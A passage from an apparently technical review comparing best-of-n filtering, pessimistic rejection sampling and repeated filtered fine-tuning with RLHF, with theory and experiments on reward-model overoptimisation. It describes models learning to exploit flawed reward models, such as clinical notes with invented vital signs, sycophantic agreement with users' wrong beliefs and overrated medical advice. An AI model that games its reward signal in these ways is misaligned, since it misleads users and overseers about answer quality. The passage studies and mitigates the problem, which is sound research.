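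Their theory also suggests that the amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. Since best-of-$n$ has a divergence of about $\log n-1$, a laboratory with ten times as many relevant comparisons could sample roughly ten times as many candidates. The theory leaves out the constants, so a laboratory can't use it to decide whether to start from 8 candidates or 80. The same slow growth appeared when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 answers to approximate the RLHF optimum, which again suggests that the two methods have the same limit.

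### How much selection can lose

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a bound on how far best-of-$n$ falls short of a chosen target distribution $\pi^*$ of good answers. One quantity in the bound is coverage, which measures how readily the reference model produces the target's answers:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If a tenth of the reference model's answers are good and the target draws only from that tenth, in the same proportions, then $C=10$. A larger number means worse coverage. The other quantity, $\varepsilon^2$, is the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers. If quality lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $n$ is large enough compared with $C$, the shortfall in expected quality is at most a constant times

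$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}\;+\;\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The left-hand term is the loss from not having sampled a good enough answer, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The right-hand term is the loss from the reward model's errors, and it grows with $n$. The right-hand term follows from the frequency cap. Because no answer can become more than $n$ times as likely, the average squared error among the selected answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, so the average error is at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. In the example with 1% exploits, suppose the exploits score just above 1 although their quality is 0. Then $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01, and the right-hand term reaches 1, the whole range of quality, at 100 candidates.

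The paper also proves a lower bound, because an upper bound alone would not show that large $n$ is harmful. For any $n$, there are cases with good coverage in which best-of-$n$ loses about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and with independent normal errors more candidates always help. But a laboratory that knows only the reward model's average error can't rule out the worst cases.

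When coverage is good, even the best choice of $n$ can leave a shortfall of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method leaves one of about $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap arises because raising $n$ makes it easier to find good answers but also increases the damage from the reward model's errors.

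### Pessimistic rejection sampling

The paper's remedy separates the two jobs. It gives each candidate the weight

$$w(x,y)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff chosen so that the weights average 1. The method then chooses among the candidates by statistical rejection sampling with these weights.

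In the earlier example, prompt A's candidates score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.2$, the cutoff is 0.53 and the weights are 1.83, 1.33, 0.83 and 0. Best-of-four would always pick the top answer, while sampling in proportion to these weights would pick it 46% of the time, the next two 33% and 21% of the time, and the last one never.

The largest possible weight is about $R_{\max}/\beta$, however many candidates there are. As with Sriraman and Block's rule, extra candidates therefore don't make a rare, overrated answer ever more likely. With the right $\beta$ and enough candidates, the shortfall is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as $n$ grows. However, the right $\beta$ depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, which a laboratory usually doesn't know.

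The weights grow in proportion to how far the score exceeds the cutoff, whereas the RLHF optimum uses exponential weights. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, rejection sampling from the exponential version can take around $e^{10}$, or 22,000, candidates per prompt. The linear version needs closer to 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With OASST, the smallest and weakest of four reward models, best-of-$n$ at first improved accuracy and then reduced it as $n$ grew, while the pessimistic method kept improving or levelled off. The table gives the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, with up to 8,192 candidates per problem:

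| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model, mostly by preventing a loss, and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also slightly favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for each case but did not tune $n$ for best-of-$n$. They suspect the gap is small because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-$n$ does nearly as well as possible in that case. Real reward models may also err in less damaging ways than a worst-case analysis allows for. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to exploit this with a different pessimistic method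 that leaves the reward model unchanged.

### Choosing $n$ and softening the choice

A laboratory can also keep best-of-$n$ and look for the right $n$. Khalaf and colleagues proved that expected true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, which makes the search simpler. Quality can rise and then fall, as in the exploit example, but it can't then rise again. The proof assumes that no two answers have the same score and that true quality is bounded.

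Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true quality ratings. It converts each score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, estimates the average true quality $q(u)$ at each percentile, and finds the $n$ that solves

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which expected quality changes with $n$, so it is zero at the peak. In the exploit example the solution is about 9.5, which agrees with the table. But the method's accuracy depends on its ratings of the highest-scoring answers. If a laboratory rated 100 randomly chosen answers, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was an exploit. In that case, the calculated optimum would be as many candidates as possible.

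Soft best-of-$n$ keeps $n$ fixed and picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-$n$, and $\lambda=0$ gives a random pick. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy rank the top 5% in reverse order of quality. With about 50 or more candidates, the answers picked by the best-tuned soft selection had about 10% higher true quality than those picked by best-of-$n$.

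They also tested more realistic errors. They trained small proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true quality rose and then fell, they could get close to the peak by tuning either $n$ or $\lambda$. In some runs the proxy disagreed with the larger reward model from the start, and not selecting at all worked best.

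Softening does not remove the trade-off. In the exploit example, if a laboratory ranks a very large pool of answers by percentile and softens the choice as well as possible, expected quality reaches 0.81, slightly less than best-of-10 achieves with far fewer candidates. With so large a pool, soft best-of-$n$ becomes the RLHF optimum for percentile scores, so the best filter and the best-tuned RLHF reach nearly the same expected quality. A well-chosen threshold does a little better than soft best-of-$n$ and RLHF because it gives the very highest scores no extra weight.

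Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of extras, with mean $\mu$, for each prompt. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its output distribution is almost the same as that of the RLHF optimum with the same expected score, and its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. It also keeps a cap on how much more likely any answer can become, equal to the average number of candidates, $\mu+1$.

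Another option is to train the reward model to score more conservatively before using it to filter. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model adversarially and then using it to select answers on a dataset of film reviews. With 16 candidates, the selected answers beat human-written ones 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the original reward model. Most of this advantage disappeared with 128 candidates, where the figures were 36.8% and 34.2%.

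### From selected answers to training data

Most of these tests used selection only at inference, where the system chose one answer from several and no model trained on the result. These tests include the best-of-$n$ experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the GSM8K test of pessimistic sampling, and the experiments with HedgeTune, soft best-of-$n$ and best-of-Poisson.

The results for the selected answers themselves carry over to dataset building, because a laboratory that uses the same rule, prompts and number of candidates gets answers from the same distribution. In the exploit example, a best-of-64 training set would be 47% exploits. Liu and colleagues showed with RSO that softened rules are also practical for building datasets. The compute needed for sampling matters less, because the laboratory samples candidates once for each prompt instead of every time a user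 asks a question.

The best $n$ for training may differ from the best $n$ for showing answers to users. A fine-tuned model may learn a common exploit more readily than expected from the data's average quality, or may fail to learn one that takes a different form in every example. A laboratory could check by fine-tuning models on datasets made with several values of $n$ and having people rate each model's answers, though choosing between models by those ratings is also a form of selection.

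Pessimistic sampling may also reject every candidate for a prompt, leaving nothing to add to the dataset. In the GSM8K test, the researchers used best-of-$n$ in such cases. A laboratory could drop the prompt instead, but that would change the mix of prompts in the dataset.

### Which answers to check by hand

Tuning any of these methods requires some information about true quality. Expert ratings are expensive, so it matters which answers experts rate. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a small number of ratings to repair a judge before training against it. The usual approach is to rate typical answers from the reference model, but these seldom include the answers that the judge overrates.

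Their alternative, envelope sampling, uses a range of plausible corrections to the judge. For each answer, it finds the highest probability that any model trained on one of those corrected judges would give that answer, and it samples answers for rating in proportion to that probability. In practice, this means starting with a model optimised against the current judge and giving extra weight to answers that model is unlikely to produce.

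They tested this on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a larger Qwen model scored how complete they were. This judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra in place of doctors to rate eight notes, had another model rewrite the judge's instructions in the light of those ratings, and trained the note-writer against the repaired judge with DPO:

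| | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After repair using typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After repair using envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage here but barely improved quality over the untrained model.

In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was initially wrong 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated, without training the model, that optimising against the unrepaired judge would raise this to 37.7%. Repairing the judge with 256 ratings of typical answers left the figure above 33%, while using 256 envelope ratings brought it down to 2.1%. Finding all the errors took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the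 original model.

In some simulations by Dandapanthula and colleagues, getting one envelope answer by rejection would have taken hundreds of thousands of attempts or more. They did not test envelope sampling with filtered SFT. Repairing the judge beforehand is still compatible with filter-only use, because the laboratory can freeze the repaired judge before using it to score any candidates.

A laboratory that filters can also find overrated answers more easily, because its filter selects them. If 1% of answers are exploits, 100 randomly chosen answers contain one on average, whereas the best-of-20 winners for 100 prompts contain about 18. Rating these winners resembles rating answers from the judge-optimised model without the extra weighting, which Dandapanthula and colleagues found was enough when the judge overrated all the bad answers equally. The full envelope did better when the judge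 overrated several kinds of answer to different degrees. Rating only the winners would also miss good answers that the reward model underrates, such as medical answers that express justified doubt, because they seldom win. The laboratory therefore needs to rate some randomly chosen answers as well.

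## Repeated filtering compared with RLHF

After one round of best-of-20, a laboratory can fine-tune the medical model on the selected answers, have the new model write 20 candidates for each question, and filter again. The frequency cap still holds in the second round, but it is now relative to the fine-tuned model instead of the original. An answer that became 20 times as likely in the first round can become 20 times as likely again in the second, which makes it 400 times as likely as it was originally.

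Suppose that fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of the selected answers exactly. If a share $F$ of the original model's answers score at or below some value, then a share $F^n$ of the selected answers do, because the best of $n$ candidates scores that low only if all $n$ do. A second round raises this share to the power $n$ again, giving $F^{n^2}$. So $t$ rounds of best-of-$n$ select as strongly as a single round of best-of-$n^t$. For example, three rounds of best-of-20 are equivalent to best-of-8,000 but require generating only 60 candidates per question, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

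Repeated filtering can remove the protection that one round offers. The advice to stop taking a prescribed drug, which wrongly gets the highest score, initially appears in one answer in 10,000. It makes up 0.2% of the selected answers after the first round, 3.9% after the second, 55% after the third and nearly all of them after the fourth. Something similar happens when the reward model gives higher scores for more of the same thing. With the reward model that adds a point for every reassuring sentence, one round of best-of-20 selects an answer with five or more such sentences on about one question in 5,000. After four rounds, 80% of the selected answers have five or more.

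### Each round as a step of RLHF

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated filtering can lead to exactly the distribution that RLHF aims for. The work was motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. The pictures that users choose end up in public datasets that can be used to train later models. This process involves no reinforcement learning, and the models are trained without scores or rejected pictures.

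In their model of selection, a user or a scorer looks at $n$ candidates and keeps one at random, with better candidates more likely to win:

$$P(\text{keep } y_i)=\frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+\dots+e^{r(y_n)}}$$

With two candidates this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model $\pi_{t+1}$ then learns the distribution of the kept answers. An answer's probability changes by the factor

$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y_2)}+\dots+e^{r(y_n)}}\right]$$

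where $y_2,\dots,y_n$ are the other candidates, drawn from $\pi_t$. The factor is always below $n$, which is the frequency cap again. As $n$ grows, the denominator approaches $n$ times the average of $e^r$ under the current model, so

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\pi_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds with the same scores, the multiplications have piled up to $e^{t\,r(y)}$:

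$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

The optimum of the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. This matches the distribution after $t$ rounds of filtering if the reference model is $\pi_0$ and $\beta=1/t$. One round is equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty of 1 per nat, and ten rounds to a penalty of 0.1 per nat.

The filtering loop has no KL penalty, so stopping early is what limits how far the model drifts from the original. If filtering continues indefinitely, the result approaches that of RLHF with no penalty. The number of rounds means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the number of rounds.

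### Three answers over eight rounds

Suppose a question has three possible answers. The reference model gives a vague answer 70% of the time, a good answer 29% of the time and an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model 1% of the time. Their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their true quality is 0.4, 1 and 0. With many candidates per round, Ferbach and colleagues' formula gives:

| Round | Matching $\beta$ | Vague | Good | Exploit | Average score | Variance of score | True quality |
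|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 1.32 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2% | 34% | 64% | 1.63 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% | 1.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.125 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first two rounds improve the model as the laboratory hoped, mostly by replacing vague answers with good ones. By the third round few vague answers remain, and the exploit starts to replace good answers instead. SFT on filtered data alone has produced overoptimisation. The average score rises in all eight rounds, so a laboratory that tracked only the score would judge every round a success.

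### Rising scores and shrinking variety

The average score rises fastest in the middle rounds, where the scores vary most. Ferbach and colleagues proved a general version of this for the average of $e^r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[e^r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^r]+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e^r)}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score the original model can reach. If all answers score the same, selection has nothing to work with and the average stays put. The bound is loose. In the three-answer example it guarantees a rise of 0.13 in the first round, and the actual rise is 0.61. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derived a sharper version for many candidates, in which the gain is the variance divided by the current average.

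The inequality also implies that the variance shrinks to zero, because each round's gain is at least proportional to the variance, and the gains must add up to a finite amount since the average can never pass the maximum. Ferbach and colleagues showed that the process converges to the original model's distribution restricted to its top-scoring answers. If several answers tie for the top score, the model keeps their original proportions, but if one answer scores even slightly above the rest, the model ends up giving only that answer.

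One test of repeated filtering used an image generator trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images, the filter kept 2,500, and the generator retrained on those. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the score was the classifier's confidence in the most likely category, whichever that was, so the filter was not set to favour any category. The categories' shares of the output still became more unequal with every round, evidently because the classifier gives higher confidence scores to some kinds of picture than others. A laboratory that filters medical answers by overall quality could lose whole styles of answer in the same way, even with no rule against them.

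### Mixing in reference data

A laboratory can slow the drift by adding answers from the reference model, or from people, to every round's training set. Let a share $\alpha$ of each round's data come from this fixed source and the rest from the filter. Suppose that some answer is at most $c$ times as likely under the current model as under the reference. Filtering makes it at most $nc$ times as likely, so after mixing the factor is at most $\alpha+(1-\alpha)nc$. If $\alpha$ is above $1-1/n$, this settles at a finite limit however many rounds follow:

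$$\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)n}$$

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the right-hand side. With four candidates and 90% reference data, no answer ever becomes more than 1.5 times as likely, and the divergence never exceeds 0.41 nats. They also proved that the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value.

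Because the argument uses only the frequency cap, it also applies to ordinary best-of-$n$. With 20 candidates, however, the guarantee requires more than 95% reference data in every round, which leaves little room for improvement. Less reference data may be enough in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a mix with two thirds real photographs kept the ten categories at roughly equal shares while the average score rose and then levelled off. If each kept image came from a group of 20, that share was far below what the guarantee requires.

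Zhao and colleagues showed that above the same threshold of $1-1/n$, the process converges to a single endpoint at a geometric rate, whatever model it starts from. It is still unknown whether the process always converges with less reference data and a finite number of candidates.

Mixing also makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the scores. Zhao and colleagues proved that without mixing, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can send the process to an endpoint that shares no answers with the old one, provided the model has answers scoring just below the maximum. The proof concerns infinitely many rounds. If two equally common answers score 1.00 and 1.01, five rounds of Ferbach and colleagues' selection make the higher-scoring one only 5% more common than the other, and 100 rounds make it 2.7 times as common. Best-of-$n$ favours the higher-scoring answer much more strongly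 because it ignores the size of the gap. In the first round, best-of-20 would almost eliminate the answer that scores 1.00.

### Which assumptions fail

The equivalence with RLHF assumes unlimited candidates, a random choice weighted by $e^r$, and a model that learns the kept distribution perfectly, and no laboratory meets any of these conditions.

Limiting the number of candidates weakens the argument least. It slows each round, because no answer can become more than $n$ times as common in a single round. In the three-answer example, the exploit becomes 4.7 times as common in the first round with unlimited candidates, but less than four times as common with four. The end result is the same, because the results on rising scores and vanishing variance hold for any $n$ of at least two.

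Laboratories also usually keep the top candidate instead of choosing at random, which makes filtering more aggressive. Four rounds of best-of-four on the same three answers raise the exploit's share to 4%, 15%, 47% and then 92%, while true quality peaks at 0.85 in the second round and falls to 0.08 in the fourth. Best-of-$n$ also matches RLHF exactly. If $u$ is the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer, and no two answers tie, then $t$ rounds multiply that answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, with $N=n^t$. This is the RLHF optimum for a reward of $\log u$, which depends only on the answer's rank, and a penalty of $\beta=1/(N-1)$. The penalty shrinks far faster than $1/t$. For best-of-20, it is 1/19 after one round, 1/399 after two and 1/7,999 after three.

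The assumption of perfect learning fails in the least predictable way. Brief fine-tuning moves a model only part of the way towards its training data. Rare good answers can disappear because they were never sampled, as may have happened to Llama 2's rhyming poems. But a network also generalises, so it can learn a habit from a few hundred examples and apply it to questions where no candidate answer showed it.

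With a pass-or-fail checker, the only reason to repeat the filtering is that the model learns imperfectly from the answers that pass. If it matched the distribution of passing answers exactly, all its new answers would pass too, and later rounds would remove nothing.

### A frozen scorer further from home

Each round of filtering produces answers a little less like the ones a frozen reward model learned from, so earlier measurements of its accuracy become less relevant. The upper bound on its average squared error grows tenfold with each round of best-of-10. Suppose scores and quality range from 0 to 1 and the error is 0.001 on the reference model's answers. The error is then at most 0.01 after one round, 0.1 after two and 1 after three, at which point the bound guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 1 anyway. The actual error may grow much more slowly, but every round favours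 answers that the reward model overrates and supplies new ones to select from.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, give a way to tell when selection by a flawed score still helps. They imagined a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. A fraction $\phi$ of the choices follow the saboteurs' score $\tilde r$ and the rest follow the real users' score $r$. With many candidates, their update rule implies

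$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[e^r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^r]+(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^r]}+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(e^r,e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

Honest choices always help. The saboteurs' choices also help if the covariance is positive, meaning that the answers saboteurs favour tend to be ones users like. If the covariance is negative, the saboteurs' choices do harm, and enough of them will lower the average.

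A faulty reward model needs no saboteur. Let it make all the choices, and write $V$ for true quality. The same algebra then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[V]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[V]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(V,e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{r}]}$$

A round improves the answers exactly when quality and $e^r$ are positively correlated among the current model's answers. In the three-answer example, their covariance is 0.18 under the reference model, 0.07 after one round and −0.43 after two, so the third round does harm. The reward model is the same throughout, but it was good at telling vague answers from good ones, and most of the vague answers are now gone from the data. Checking the reward model against human ratings before the first round is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in the third, and a laboratory would need to rate a fresh sample from each new model.

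Wei and Zhang point out that adding real data is not a sufficient defence against this, because their guarantee of improvement no longer holds once the covariance turns negative. If half of each round's data in the three-answer example came from the reference model, the exploit would still settle at 37% of answers, and true quality would settle at 0.39, down from the original 0.57. With 90% reference data, the exploit would stay at 1.6% and quality would reach 0.58, barely above the original.

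Honest disagreement between raters is much less harmful. Zhao and colleagues model each choice as depending on a shared score plus a random personal taste. If those tastes vary in the same way for every answer, repeated selection without mixing still converges on the answers with the highest shared score.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simpler setting, linear regression on synthetic data that a verifier has screened. Over many rounds, the estimate moves to the value built into the verifier, which is the true value if the verifier is unbiased. If the verifier is slightly biased, screening helps at first by reducing noise, but performance then levels off or gets worse as the bias accumulates.

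Updating the reward model between rounds can reduce overoptimisation, a correction that repeated filtering with a frozen reward model lacks. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold-standard reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased with each iteration as the reward models came to match the gold standard better, although the gains began to level off after three iterations. Restarting each iteration from the base model was the most robust choice, but it limited how far the model could improve.

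### RAFT against reinforcement learning

In theory, many rounds of filtering should end up close to reinforcement learning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how close the two are on mathematics problems with known answers. Its filtering method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), samples four answers to each of 1,024 problems, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the current model on them and repeats the process. RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO. It weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, and it clips that weight so that no single token can dominate an update.

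They compared these with two methods that also learn from wrong answers. The first, REINFORCE, used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for the group of answers to the same problem, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

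The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The first four columns of scores are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and the last is for the smaller general model LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct.

| Method | Math500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad Bench | Qwen average | LLaMA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 13.1 |
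| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT achieved most of GRPO's improvement, and RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models. PPO scored 52.5 and 26.9, below RAFT++ in both cases. Xiong and colleagues left out the popular AIME 2024 test because it has only 30 problems and gave very noisy results.

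RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed sharply around the hundredth iteration, and GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++. Once it was low, the model kept writing similar solutions, so its samples rarely contained a new way to solve a problem it was failing. This looks like a practical case of the shrinking variety that Ferbach and colleagues describe. The rapid fall in entropy also explains the early lead, since concentrating on answers that already work improves performance immediately.

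The loss of entropy depends partly on the clipping limit. Raising the upper limit on token weights from 1.2 to 1.28 preserved more entropy in the LLaMA model and improved RAFT++'s performance late in training.

They also changed one thing at a time on the LLaMA model to find out what made GRPO better than REINFORCE. Dropping the problems on which all four answers were wrong brought the largest improvement. Dropping those with four correct answers did little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. Neither kind of problem affects GRPO's updates, because when all the rewards are equal, each one minus the average is zero. REINFORCE makes all four wrong answers less likely, with no correct answer to make more likely instead. A version of REINFORCE that drops both kinds of problem scored 56.4 on the Qwen model and 28.5 on LLaMA, level with GRPO. Much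 of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE therefore comes from filtering, although it filters whole problems and not just answers.

### Three rounds or three hundred

RAFT samples from an updated model at every iteration, hundreds of times. Laboratories that filter datasets tend to run only a few rounds, which leaves a much wider gap between filtering and RL. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts. GRPO beat a single round of filtering by 10.9 percentage points. Three rounds recovered 3.2 of those points, or about 30%, but gained almost nothing on kinds of problems that weren't in training.

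Even the 3.2-point gain is uncertain, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.2, and re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The three-round model also took more training steps than the one-round model, so fresh samples may not account for the whole gain. The remaining 7.7 points reflect the combined effect of everything else GRPO did differently: it learned from failures, compared answers within a group, used a higher learning rate, generated more answers and refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three.

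Taken together with Xiong and colleagues' results, this fits the theory reasonably well. A few rounds of filtering stay well short of reinforcement learning, while a few hundred come close to it. But the two experiments used different set-ups, and neither varied only the number of rounds across that whole range.

### Learning only from correct answers

In *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning*, Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that imitating correct answers is sufficient to learn the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. They reason that if the reward is simply right or wrong, and a share $p$ of a model's answers are right, then best-of-$n$ with a large $n$ picks each right answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)/p$, which no longer depends on $n$.

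This is strictly true only as the penalty goes to zero. With any positive $\beta$, the RLHF optimum still gives some wrong answers. At a pass rate of 20% and $\beta=0.25$, for example, it answers correctly 93% of the time, while a model that perfectly imitated the correct answers would never be wrong. The relative probabilities of the correct answers are the same for every $\beta$, as *Wrong the Same Way* also proves, so filtering and RLHF differ here only in how often the model answers incorrectly.

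OREAL, the training method that Lyu and colleagues built on this theorem, learns from correct answers but also lowers the probability of wrong ones, with a weight that depends on the pass rate. It uses a learned reward model to decide which tokens in a solution matter most. OREAL training raised the MATH-500 score of a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 92.8% to 94.0%, but we can't tell from that result how much the correct answers contributed alone.

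Xu and Fang (2026) test this more directly in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*. Their method, Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO), trains a model only on its own correct answers, sampled afresh at each step. They argue that penalising a few wrong answers teaches the model little, because there are so many ways to be wrong, and that wrong answers lose probability anyway as correct ones gain it.

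POPO also has several parts that plain filtering lacks. It gives more weight to the correct answers that the model finds most likely. It keeps the model's internal representations close to those of a slowly updated copy of itself, and it rewards entropy, the quantity that collapsed in RAFT++. Xu and Fang report how often at least one of eight attempts is correct, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

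| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 44.0 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.1 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 50.5 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 60.0 | 65.6 | 66.2 |

POPO's most prominent result is weak evidence that it outperforms GRPO. On AIME 2025, the Qwen-Math-7B model scored 36.67% with POPO and 30.00% with GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30. On R1-Distill-7B, POPO scored slightly below GRPO on three of the five benchmarks. Xu and Fang tested no model larger than eight billion parameters.

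The additions seem to matter more than dropping wrong answers. On AIME 2025 and Olympiad problems, the smallest model averaged 37.3 with the full method. Weighting all correct answers equally, which is closer to an ordinary filter, reduced that to 32.9, slightly below GRPO's 33.3. Removing the slow updates to the copy reduced it to 30.9. Repeated filtering can compete with reinforcement learning on these problems, but apparently only when something else keeps the model's answers varied.

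Correct answers are not always better to keep than incorrect ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains only on answers that a checker has rejected, in a setting where rejections are more trustworthy than passes. Measured by whether any of 16 attempts was correct, its method had the best average of the reinforcement learning methods compared and came first in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO won the tenth, on the benchmark where the checker caught the smallest share of wrong answers. Whether to train on accepted or rejected answers may depend mainly on which of the checker's verdicts are reliable.

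### Checkers and learned reward models

In the comparisons with RAFT and POPO, a checker scores training answers against a known solution. OREAL combines such rules with a large language model that judges whether the final answer is correct. Unlike a learned reward model, a frozen checker doesn't become less reliable as the model's answers change during training. The answer to an equation is the same in round 100 as in round one, however unusual the working has become, so the covariance between score and quality stays positive even if some bad reasoning reaches the right result. A checker also gives all correct answers the same score, so filtering doesn't favour the ones it overrates most.

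These experiments therefore compare how well the methods optimise a score that is nearly right. Their benchmarks check final answers to mathematics problems, as the training signal does, so they could hardly have revealed overoptimisation. The experiments don't show whether hundreds of rounds of filtering with a frozen, learned reward model would exploit its flaws as badly as RLHF does. Gao and colleagues compared true quality at equal proxy scores, but their filter was a single round of best-of-$n$.

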